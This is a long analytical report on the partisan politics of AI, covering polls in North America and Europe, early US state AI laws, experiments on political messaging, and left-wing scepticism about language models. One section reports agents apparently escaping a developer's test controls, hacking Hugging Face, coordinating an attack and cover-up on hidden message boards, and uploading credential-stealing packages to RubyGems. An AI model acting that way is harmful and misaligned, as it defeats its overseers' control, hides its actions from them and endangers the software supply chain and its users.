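In Toronto, Canada, conservatives were slightly more favourable to AI. *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, by Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, uses a survey of about 5,400 residents from the summer of 2023, who placed themselves on a scale from left to right. Being one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) further to the right was associated with a rise of only 0.04 standard deviations in support for using AI and 0.08 in the belief that its use should be encouraged.

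The parties lined up in a different order. Voters for the centre-left Liberals, who were then in government, supported AI's use more than average, and voters for the left-wing New Democrats supported it less than average. Conservative voters were about average. Voters for the right-wing populist People's Party were furthest below average, but there were only 76 of them. Mansell and colleagues suggest that populist voters on both left and right worry more about losing jobs to automation, but they could not test the idea. Their sample was also lopsided because people chose whether to take part. More than half had voted Liberal in 2021 and only a tenth Conservative, though each party won about a third of the national vote.

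### Comparing different questions and years

None of these surveys can be compared directly with the American polls of 2026, because even small changes in a question can reorder the parties. In a Toronto survey that put both questions to the same people, Conservative voters were average in their support for using AI but keener than Liberals on encouraging its use. Support for regulation did not necessarily collapse between 2023, when 90 per cent of Germans wanted legal requirements, and 2024, when 64 per cent of Germans, Italians and Americans wanted intervention. The later question covered automation as well as AI and asked whether "politicians" should intervene, which is a less attractive prospect than a law.

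The studies also defined "left" and "right" differently. Cremaschi and colleagues used voting intention, Mansell and colleagues used past votes and self-placement, and Lundgren and Tallberg used economic opinions. An American who wants the government to reduce inequality but votes for Trump would count as left-wing by economic opinions and right-wing by voting intention.

Timing is the most serious difficulty, because the American gap is new. Republicans were still the more worried party in 2023, when the German and Toronto surveys took place. In December 2025, when Lundgren and Tallberg were collecting their data, the two parties' voters held similar views on regulation. So the near-zero result for ideology doesn't show that other countries differ from the United States, which might have produced much the same result at the time. A proper test would ask the same questions in several countries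 now and report the gap between left and right in each.

### British voters

In Britain, the centre-left party has courted AI companies while in government. Labour had promised in opposition to set binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. In January 2025, its government presented a plan of 50 recommendations to the House of Commons. The minister promised partnership with leading companies and called data centres the "industrial engines of the AI age" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Critch and Luke write in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?* that the plan would increase Britain's computing capacity twentyfold, but that the country lacks the hardware and energy infrastructure that AI needs.

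Labour's remaining voters seem comfortable with AI, which suggests that being on the left doesn't in itself make people hostile to it. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reported in June 2026 that they used AI more than other parties' voters did. The research group More in Common found that they were also more trusting of new technology in general, while supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, put less trust than others in every institution that might introduce it.

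Part of the explanation is that voters worried about AI have left Labour. Stone (2026) surveyed 2,911 adults and ran five focus groups for *The UK AI Compass*, a report by the consultancy Diffusion. Stone found that Labour had lost more than half of the people who put it in power, and that those leaving were the most worried about AI. Suppose that 100 people voted Labour and 50 of them worried about AI. If 35 of the worried and 15 of the others then left, the worried share of Labour's remaining voters would fall from 50 to 30 per cent without anybody changing their mind. They may not have left because of AI, and the report doesn't claim that AI was the only reason.

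Among the voters who left, those who had given up on the political system tended towards Reform, and those who thought it could still be repaired tended towards the Greens, on the left. British voters unhappy with the government's approach to AI can therefore turn to a party on either the left or the right, whereas Americans have one large opposition party. Diffusion tested several ways of presenting AI regulation, and only describing it as reining in the power of billionaires appealed to both groups of departing voters.

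The British evidence fits the idea that people view AI more favourably when their own party is in power. The governing party's voters were relatively favourable to AI in Toronto under the Liberals, in Britain under Labour and in the United States under Trump, and Republicans were the more worried party while Biden was president. Toronto's Conservatives were an exception, as they were keen to encourage AI while in opposition. People who trust the government may also trust most institutions, including the ones selling AI. But which party holds power explains the American reversal better than ideology does, because the two American parties did not swap views on markets and the state between 2023 and 2026.

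British opinion on AI may yet harden. City AM reported that in June 31 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next three years, while 28 per cent expected a negative one. By September, after a series of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing concern. The next month Freedman's newsletter carried *AI as the next political divide*, a guest post by the polling company Focaldata. That divide still seems to lie ahead, since the sharpest British argument over AI has so far taken place inside Labour.

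### Labour's argument over resisting AI

Labour is divided over whether a country that depends on foreign AI companies can oppose them without harming itself. *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, published in April 2026 on LabourList, a website for Labour supporters, argues that it can't, because Britain's globalised service economy relies heavily on American technology investment. If Britain limited AI or shut out the big companies, the article argues, it would lose a share of the gains and risk making its voice "irrelevant in DC and San Francisco", where others are deciding the technology's future. The article recommends redistributing the profits, protecting workers and pressing companies to reduce their effect on the climate. It also criticises people on the left who dismiss AI as "fancy autocomplete" or a marketing ploy.

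This argument applies the exclusion claim to a country instead of a party. The economic half is easier to accept, since investors can go elsewhere. The half about influence assumes that a friendly Britain would be heard, which people near the top of the Labour Party doubted. Computer Weekly, citing the Financial Times, reported that Andy Burnham's team considered the courtship of American technology firms a "geopolitical failure" that had missed its aims and put the government at odds with its own voters. The European Union hosts few of the leading companies, but it has passed a law that binds them because they want access to its customers. Britain has a much smaller market, so it could not simply copy that approach.

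Others in the party object on environmental grounds. *AI regulation is key to Labour's climate credibility* (2026) cites an estimate from the energy regulator, Ofgem, that proposed data centres could need more electricity than the whole country now uses at its peak. Developers may not build all of these data centres, but building even a fraction of them would make the government's climate promises harder to keep.

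Labour's leaders have their own reasons to avoid a fight between left and right over AI. Morgan McSweeney, a former Downing Street chief of staff, told a conference in Prague that the real contest was between democrats and authoritarians, and that political movements had to learn to use AI as well as regulate it. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected Burnham's difficulty to be balancing priorities at home against a harsher international environment.

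### Why Europe's left parties have not taken up generative AI

Some thinkers on the left once wanted much more automation. *Inventing the Future*, by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, called for full automation and a universal basic income so that people could work less without becoming poorer. Generative AI looks like the technology they were waiting for. In *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, Kayser-Bril asked why no major left party had made it a cause.

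German left-wing manifestos gave little attention to how the gains from AI should be shared. In 2024 the Social Democrats wrote that gains in digital productivity should shorten working hours, but they dropped the line from their 2025 platform. Die Linke, which is further left, asked for the benefits of AI and robotics to be "shared fairly" at the end of a 60-page manifesto. Tobias Woelki, a Die Linke politician who works on digital issues, told Kayser-Bril that the party had concentrated on discrimination by algorithms, surveillance and automated management because voters found them more tangible. Over the previous two years, the party had also begun to talk about ownership and power.

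Ownership is the main obstacle to a left-wing case for AI. Williams said his kind of automation would require public control of the technology, probably through the state. Kayser-Bril points out that this would be less radical than it sounds, since European states controlled radio and television for decades. But private companies own generative AI, so a party that campaigned for more of it today would be campaigning for those companies to grow.

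Kayser-Bril also argued that the technology could not replace people on any meaningful scale and that European productivity had fallen since 2020. This argument has held up less well than the rest of his case. Productivity across a whole economy depends on energy prices, the pandemic and how quickly firms adopt new tools, so it is a poor measure of what AI systems can do. By April 2026, LabourList was warning readers that AI companies had begun to judge some of their own models too powerful for public release.

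Battiston and colleagues' explanation applies to parties of every kind. Nobody yet knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long run, so parties can't tell which voters to appeal to, and the public's fairly moderate views give populists little to exploit. They add that centre-left parties can't rely on redistribution either, because talking about AI doesn't make voters want more of it. Their own results are more favourable to the centre-left, since all three statements they tested slightly raised support for redistribution.

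## How AI turns into a party issue

In 2019 Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously to regulate software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. Two years later Colorado's legislators split along party lines over how insurers use algorithms. AI was new to both legislatures, and neither party had a settled position on it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines these and other early state laws to find out what makes legislators treat a new subject as a party matter. Its evidence bears on the second link of the exclusion claim, in which leaders take up a difference of opinion and AI becomes a party issue.

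### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can divide legislators by party, beginning with how a bill's supporters define the problem. Supporters might object to a hiring algorithm because applicants can't see how it works, or because it discriminates by race. The parties have argued about racial discrimination for decades, so most legislators know which side to take on the second objection but not the first.

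Whether AI becomes a party issue also depends on the policy tool. A law can require companies to disclose their use of AI, or it can require them to report data, pass tests or stop using a system. When the requirements are heavier, the parties return to their old argument about the size of government.

Legislators also notice who speaks for and against a bill. When civil-rights groups are on one side and business associations on the other, each party recognises its usual allies. Academics can sometimes get both parties to listen.

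The last trigger is the policy field that supporters attach the bill to. Political scientists call an established field, such as insurance or criminal justice, a "subsystem" because it has its own lobbyists, favoured solutions and habitual arguments. AI affects many fields, so a bill's supporters can often pick the one where they expect least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It differs from the more familiar "venue shopping", in which campaigners choose between institutions, such as a court and a legislature.

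These choices tend to be made together. Someone who wants a bill to tackle racial bias will probably also invite civil-rights groups to testify and ask companies for data on race. A single vote therefore rarely shows which one divided the parties.

### Idaho and Illinois

The Idaho bill dealt with pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely defendants are to cause trouble if a court releases them. It originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. At the committee hearing, Representative Hartgen disputed that they were biased. A spokesman for the state's criminal defence lawyers also opposed the bill, arguing that cash bail already treated poor defendants unfairly and that bias in algorithms was only theoretical by comparison.

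The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, changed his argument, now stressing that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each fact about a defendant. After the bill narrowly passed committee, he agreed to remove the requirement on bias. The final version gave the public a right to inspect the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets, and no legislator voted against it.

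The sponsor also had help from an industry that the technology threatened. Companies that insure bail bonds lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the head of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting the bill. Republican legislators who listen to business were therefore hearing from an industry that wanted regulation. Some of the bill's early opponents grew more interested after a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The discussion had moved from criminal justice to the government's use of technology in general.

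Jacobson and colleagues read the Idaho case as evidence that legislators who divide over racial bias can agree on transparency. But the bill changed along with the argument for it. Legislators may have liked the new version because it required less, and might have voted for it whatever its sponsor said about bias.

In 2019 Illinois became the first state to regulate AI in hiring, by requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Supporters presented notification as an uncontroversial principle for any technology, and two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered in favour. The law passed with votes from both parties. One Democrat, Representative Flowers, warned that notification alone might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI.

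In 2021 the legislature considered an amendment on discrimination. It would require employers that relied solely on AI to decide whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants, interviewees and recruits to the state. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment as a minimal burden, with no fee or certificate. Other legislators thought even reporting was too much to ask of small businesses, and a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted no. The division was modest, but there had been little sign of one two years earlier.

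Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the first Illinois law rested on a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats could accept notification as a first step towards stronger rules, while Republicans could accept it as a way to approve the technology and avoid such rules. They would disagree only once somebody proposed the next step. The same could happen with rules for frontier AI. Parties that agree companies should publish their safety policies might still disagree on letting a federal agency block a model's release.

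### Two bills in Colorado

The sharpest contrast is between two laws that Colorado passed a year apart. The 2021 law required insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination against protected groups and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve organisations campaigning for civil rights, consumers or economic justice supported it, and no academics testified. Legislators faced a familiar contest between business and its critics, and they voted along party lines.

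The 2022 law restricted facial recognition. It paused new purchases by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a working group to develop permanent ones. All six academics who gave evidence supported it. The only two witnesses against it came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a young company with little history of lobbying. Potential users of the technology disagreed. The police chiefs' association wanted a pause until there was clear guidance, while the director of the Colorado Information Sharing Consortium argued that the tools could improve public safety. Republicans were also divided, and some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill voted for this one.

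Two votes are too few to show how many Republicans the academics persuaded, because the bills differed in several ways. The insurance law regulated private companies, while the facial-recognition law regulated the state, and a Republican who dislikes government interference in business can consistently want to limit government surveillance. The facial-recognition bill also covered schools, not just policing, which kept it from becoming an ordinary argument about crime.

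In Colorado, the pause on purchases won more Republican votes than the testing and reporting rules for insurers, even though it was the stronger measure. This is good evidence against the simpler theory that Republicans oppose AI laws in proportion to how strict they are.

Legislatures enacted 19 measures specifically about AI between 2019 and 2022. Only six regulated its use, and Jacobson and colleagues examined five of those. Because the study covers only bills that became law, it will make early AI politics look more co-operative than it was if party conflict killed other bills. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who has also studied state AI legislation, described only slight differences between the parties over where government should regulate.

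### What legislators and local officials thought

Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Legislators from the two parties were similarly worried about AI's social and ethical risks, but they differed on what the government should do and on some uses of the technology.

| View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
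|---|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Would support a privacy law | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Government needs to regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51 | 18 | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53 | 48 | 5 |
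| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28 | 31 | −3 |

Most Republicans who did not want formal regulation still wanted some government involvement. Fifty-three per cent preferred that the government monitor companies and offer incentives, and only 8 per cent preferred to let companies regulate themselves. About two-thirds of all legislators thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly on this.

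These figures come from 129 responses to emails the researchers sent to 7,355 legislators, a response rate of about 2 per cent, and staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if the sample were random and everyone answered every question, the 29-point gap on formal regulation would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The 12-point gap on automating work could easily be due to chance. The small sample also weakens the findings of agreement, because a survey this size would usually miss a true gap of ten points.

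The wording of the questions may have widened some gaps. The question on policing mentioned civil-rights groups and arrests in minority neighbourhoods. The one on self-driving cars mentioned accidents and hacking, and the parties hardly differed on it. So the legislators may have been reacting partly to how the questions defined the problem, as Jacobson and colleagues' theory would predict. Jacobson and colleagues also cite research in which Democratic members of the public were more willing than others to support police use of AI for purposes such as predicting crime, so Democratic politicians were not simply repeating their voters' opinions.

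Many of the questions came from an earlier study, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 3,524 American adults in the spring of 2021. It found that general values helped to explain views of AI, including individualism, which includes a preference for limited government, and egalitarianism, the wish for greater equality between groups. Both line up loosely with the American parties, so someone with no opinion about AI can react along party lines once a debate turns to racial inequality or government power. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape views of AI and not the other way round, which was reasonable in 2021, when few people were discussing the technology.

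The party difference that matters most for the exclusion claim may be over whose advice to take. When legislators were asked to rank seven sources of advice on AI policy, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to academics and international bodies. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support laws to increase the government's own expertise in AI. A government that has few experts and trusts companies will tend to let companies supply the details of its rules. Companies would then gain influence over the drafting, and other outsiders would lose it, including Republicans who distrust the industry.

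The parties did agree on one source, academic researchers and think tanks, which both ranked second on average when asked about AI's ethical and social effects.

Party positions on AI could still move closer together among local officials. Democratic local policymakers supported regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans in 2022 and 2023, but Republicans shifted towards majority support between those years.

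### Beliefs about winners and losers

Politicians can divide voters over AI more easily if voters already disagree about whom it will help and harm. In November 2023, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would complement workers or replace them, and how it would affect things like wages, hiring and prices. Their article, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, groups people by the pattern of their answers.

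The researchers used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups and that a person's chance of giving each answer depends on their group. A computer then searches for the group sizes and chances that best fit everyone's answers.

A simplified example shows how the method places one person. Suppose that half the population belongs to a pessimistic group, whose members have a 90 per cent chance of saying that AI will replace workers and an 80 per cent chance of saying that it will reduce hiring. The other half belongs to an optimistic group, whose members have chances of 10 and 20 per cent. Within each group, one answer doesn't affect the other. A pessimist then has a 72 per cent chance of giving both gloomy answers (0.9 × 0.8), and an optimist has a 2 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.2). Someone who gives both answers therefore has a 72/74 chance, or about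 97 per cent, of being a pessimist.

*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four groups, which it calls Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains. Complementers expect AI to make workers more capable, and Substituters expect it to replace them. Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects its promoters promise, and Uncertains don't know what to expect. The researchers chose these names, and people in the same group may not feel they have anything in common politically.

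Even so, the groups wanted different policies and tended to vote differently. People who saw AI as a threat preferred to delay job losses. More optimistic people favoured helping workers adapt, for example through retraining (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these differences.

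It is less obvious which politicians would benefit. According to Magistro, Substituters were more likely to support restrictions on immigration, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. In the United States, Republicans usually campaign for restrictions on immigration, while Democrats are more comfortable with the taxes and regulation. A politician from either party could tell these voters that the government must protect their jobs.

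A conjoint experiment in the same survey, reported by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, found a different partisan split from today's. The experiment varied how generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad) would change jobs and prices. People cared at least as much about prices as about jobs. They generally preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most strongly, and Magistro and colleagues saw this as an emerging partisan divide.

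By 2026 Democrats had become the more worried party. The experiment compared AI with offshoring, so it doesn't prove that Democrats liked AI in itself. But anyone using the 2023 results to predict which party would turn against AI could easily have picked the Republicans. Politicians could appeal to beliefs about winners and losers, but those beliefs didn't determine which party would oppose AI.

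The voters' politics may also shape their beliefs. A Democrat could conclude that AI will destroy jobs after watching Trump praise the industry, but a single survey would show only that the belief correlates with party, not which came first. No existing dataset tracks such beliefs over time, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. The foundation is funding four surveys by Magistro over 18 months, with 2,000 people in each.

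*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought AI would complement workers, and they preferred long-term policies. Their constituents were more likely to expect AI to replace workers and wanted protection from immediate harm. A party that took the voters' side could gain support, at least until its rivals adopted the same position.

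### Experiments on messages and messengers

Jacobson and colleagues explain how legislators divide, and Borwein and colleagues explain what voters might divide over, but neither study shows that voters follow party cues on AI. Researchers could check this directly by asking people about the same proposal, such as compulsory testing of frontier models, and telling some that Trump supports it, others that Democratic leaders do, and the rest nothing about who supports it. If Trump's name raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats, the size of those changes would measure the effect of the cue.

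Most experiments on AI vary the message but leave parties out, so few come close to this design. An early example is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, in which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people supported AI more after reading about "social progress" than after reading about a "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short one about AI and the environment, attributed to a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, a text about AI saving energy raised people's opinion of AI's environmental effect by 21 points, and one about AI's energy use lowered it by 29. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies changed much less, rising by five points after the negative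 text and falling by four after the positive one, though the fall could have been due to chance.

The messenger hardly mattered, but the experiment used scientists and news outlets, which are poor substitutes for party leaders because readers may have no loyalty to them. The experiment is better evidence of how dislike spreads, since reading about energy use also made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, by about 11 points. A politician who attacks data centres over electricity could therefore make voters more hostile to AI in general without mentioning any other danger.

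Mitts and Raviv (2024) also varied both message and source in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, a survey experiment covering racial bias, automation and language models. Testing a party cue requires separating the two, because otherwise people persuaded by an argument can appear to be following the person making it out of loyalty.

For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), researchers told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. This tests whether people excuse misconduct by their own side, not whether they adopt its policies.

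*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the clearest sign that partisan messages can change how people respond to AI. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Warning participants that the chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive. Politicians who accuse AI of favouring the other side could therefore reduce their supporters' trust in its answers. The experiment doesn't show that such accusations would change anyone's view of AI regulation.

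Some evidence suggests that voters resist their leaders on AI. Toscano and Stone gave people a candidate with a randomly assigned party and position on AI, then looked separately at Trump voters in the 17 states where he did best in 2024. These voters strongly favoured candidates who opposed AI companies, even though Trump and Republican leaders in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating the industry. They may have disagreed with the leadership or not known its position. The candidates were hypothetical, so the result can't show what these voters would do if Trump told them directly which position to take.

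The experiment by Battiston and colleagues points to another limit. Statements by fictitious politicians generally drew opinions together, but they increased polarisation among some people, including those over 65 and those whose jobs AI was most likely to affect. A party looking for voters to mobilise might start with these groups, but it would have to overcome the tendency of everyone else's opinions to converge.

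### The timing of the change

The case that leaders made AI a party issue rests mainly on timing, because it has not been tested directly. Pew Research Center (2025) found the two parties' supporters equally concerned in June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office. By early 2026, after his order against state AI laws, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. We would expect this sequence if Republicans were following Trump and Democrats were reacting against him.

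Axios noted that the partisan shift in AI companies' reputations came as the White House changed hands and AI advanced faster. Voters could have responded to more capable systems, fears about their jobs or data centres near their homes without any cue from a politician. Those causes would better explain why concern grew overall than why the two parties moved apart.

The cue explanation fits Republicans better than Democrats. Republican concern fell between 2023 and 2025. Trump returned to office during that period, but we can't tell from the two surveys how much of the fall came after his return. Among Democrats, most of the rise in concern came before he returned, so dislike of his AI policy in office can't have caused that earlier rise.

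Party strategists also study voters before deciding what cues to send. In March 2026 ITIF, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, published *Polling as Propaganda*, which attacked a report on AI and the cost of living by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. ITIF complained that the report's real purpose was to find which statement about AI most "increases support for Democrats". If so, the firm was looking for worries that voters already had and that Democratic candidates could use. A candidate who repeats the most successful line is following public opinion, but is also giving a party cue to voters who haven't yet thought about AI.

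## How dislike of AI can take people out of the technical debate

The exclusion claim depends partly on dislike of AI turning into withdrawal from technical and policy work. Kagan-Kans described how this could happen on the American left in an essay for the AI newsletter Transformer in early 2026. His argument has four steps:

1. Left-wing magazines and commentators adopt the view that a language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, only predicts the next word.
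2. This description seems to settle what such a system can ever do, so they stop following the evidence about its abilities.
3. Investors are nevertheless spending trillions of dollars on AI, so these writers conclude that the industry is running a con.
4. Preparing for powerful AI then looks pointless, because the bubble will burst by itself.

Anyone who follows the argument to the end goes from being hostile to AI, to dismissing its capabilities, to staying out of the technical debate. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had already complained that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. He thought whoever reached a big problem first would set the rules for debating it.

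### What predicting the next word involves

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a computer checks those probabilities against the token that came next in a book or on a web page, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely.

The usual penalty for a poor prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1 after "The capital of France is", the penalty is 2.3, compared with 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write a reply, the model chooses a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

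This account is accurate, but it does not explain how the model predicts well. Suppose the training text includes sums of two eight-digit numbers. There are about eight quadrillion possible pairs, far more than any collection of text could contain, so a model could not memorise all the answers. If it reliably predicts the digits after the equals sign, even for sums it has never seen, it must have learned some method of adding.

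Kagan-Kans makes a broader version of this point. He argues that a model probably has to build representations of the world to predict text across millions of different cases, and that the results look a lot like understanding. The critic Gita Jackson rejects this in a reply for Aftermath, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, writing that doing maths billions of times doesn't make the basic process any more substantial.

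Jackson is right that repetition alone adds nothing, but training changes the model at every round, and the dispute is about what those changes produce. Jackson also points out that AI often miscounts the Rs in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks instead of letters, which makes spelling unusually hard for them. The mistake is a good reason to check a chatbot's answers, but it is weak evidence about the model's other abilities.

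Besides training models to predict the next word, developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses people prefer, and they train "reasoning" models to work through problems step by step.

### Bender's argument about meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is the academic most responsible for the word-prediction view. In 2021 she and three colleagues, including Timnit Gebru, published a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". The phrase means that a model pieces together likely sequences of words without understanding what they refer to. The paper has about 8,000 citations. Its subject was the dangers of ever-larger models, so Bender and her colleagues plainly thought that a model could be dangerous without understanding language.

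Bender's central claim is that a model trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. This is a stronger claim than the nickname suggests.

The best defence of the claim is a thought experiment about a mirror-image Earth, where most people write with the hand that we would call the left. They speak English, except that they call this hand the "right" one. Their books would match ours word for word, so a model trained on them would be identical to one trained on ours. Yet "right" means opposite things on the two planets, and no amount of text could determine which meaning the word has when the model uses it.

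The same case shows that the claim implies little about what a model can do. If someone on either planet asked the model for directions to the station, the directions would work. A model could lack meaning in Bender's sense and still write software, pass exams or help somebody make a weapon. Kagan-Kans calls her view more of a philosophical definition than an empirical description, since no improvement in performance could count against it. That objection is fair to people who use the claim to predict what AI will be able to do, but less fair to Bender, who accepts that machine learning is useful for well-defined tasks such as spell-checking.

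Bender's claim also covers only models trained on form alone. When developers reward a model for code that passes a test, the reward depends on what happened when a computer ran the code. Bender could answer that the reward is just another symbol, but then it is hard to say what kind of experience would be enough, or why signals from the eyes and ears are different.

Other academics think AI can be important whether or not it understands anything. Underwood describes how Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans treat AI as a "cultural technology", like libraries or the printing press. The printing press transformed European religion and politics without understanding anything.

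### When the next word is a command

The argument that AI cannot matter because it only predicts words became much harder to defend in the summer of 2026. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. If the words the model predicts are an instruction to log in to a server, the software tries to log in.

In late July OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company had meant to keep the agents apart and had told them not to use the web, according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). A month later, a 91-page report by outside researchers revealed a much larger operation. About 1,200 agents had planned the attack and then a cover-up on secret message boards they had built (Futrelle, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*,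 2026), leaving tens of thousands of messages.

In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. The researchers who uncovered this said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords and other credentials. OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign".

A sceptic could correctly describe everything the agents did as next-word prediction, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face. Next-word prediction therefore doesn't limit the consequences in the way the second step of Kagan-Kans's argument requires.

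Futrelle notes that the agents were persistent and well co-ordinated but not superhumanly intelligent. The incident doesn't settle whether they understood anything or prove that AI will wipe out humanity. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's researchers, wrote that the episode felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. There is no agreed way to measure that distance, so her remark is best read as an informed expression of alarm.

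Left-wing responses to that month's warnings varied more than the label "denial" suggests. The British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Nathan Robinson, who publishes an American left-wing magazine, asked by what mechanism AI could kill everyone on Earth. Safety researchers ought to be able to answer Robinson's question, and someone who asks it is still taking part in the technical debate.

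### The industry as a con

Critics who think AI can do very little need another explanation for the money and attention it attracts. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe AI as "a bill of goods" sold to line someone's pockets. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction and technology writer who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", says technology companies mainly need to convince the market that they will keep growing.

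People can use the same reasoning to dismiss warnings about AI. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. On this view, executives who say AI might destroy the world are advertising their products.

Companies do have a motive to exaggerate, especially when they are raising money, but the events of 2026 don't fit well with the idea that warnings about AI are marketing. In the RubyGems case, outsiders raised the alarm and the company played it down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He might be wrong about the danger, but he gave up his job to say so, and it's hard to see a commercial motive.

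Kagan-Kans also accuses the left of contradicting itself over jobs. Doctorow says that bosses are replacing productive workers with AI that doesn't work properly, while Bender and Hanna say that AI won't take your job but will make it worse. These claims are more coherent than Kagan-Kans allows, because managers make bad purchases and workers can still lose their jobs to a cheap, poor substitute. The critics have more trouble explaining why customers and employers would keep paying for such a substitute year after year.

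The last step is the belief that AI will fade on its own. In autumn 2025 the magazine N+1 predicted that the bubble would burst and that AI's progress, "already slowing", would stall. Three much stronger models appeared within weeks. A crash could still come, but existing models would survive it, as the internet survived the dot-com crash of 2000.

The left-wing essayist deBoer makes a more careful case for waiting in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, where he writes that the best bet is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. He has also argued that a real transformation won't need people shouting at everyone to pay attention. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* replied that change might come suddenly rather than gradually, so some thinking in advance would be wise. DeBoer's bet will be right on most days, but it is a poor basis for policy because some unlikely events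 are harmful enough to prepare for, which is why people insure their houses against fire.

Even complete sceptics have reasons to work on AI policy. Someone who thinks that AI makes jobs worse has a reason to campaign for workplace rules. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the journalist Brian Merchant presents AI as the latest weapon in a centuries-old struggle between bosses and workers, which gives unions good reason to bargain over it. Dismissing AI's capabilities removes only the motive to work on policy for systems that don't exist yet. A party that expects AI to stall has no reason to train people who can judge whether a company's tests would detect a dangerous model.

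### Why the view spread

Kagan-Kans offers several causes, starting with researchers leaving universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at the University of Cambridge, told him that the people most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately gone into industry, partly because their work needs so much computing power. The academics who remain are therefore more sceptical on average, and left-wing readers tend to trust academics over companies. Kagan-Kans thinks the split has probably made industry too optimistic and universities too doubtful.

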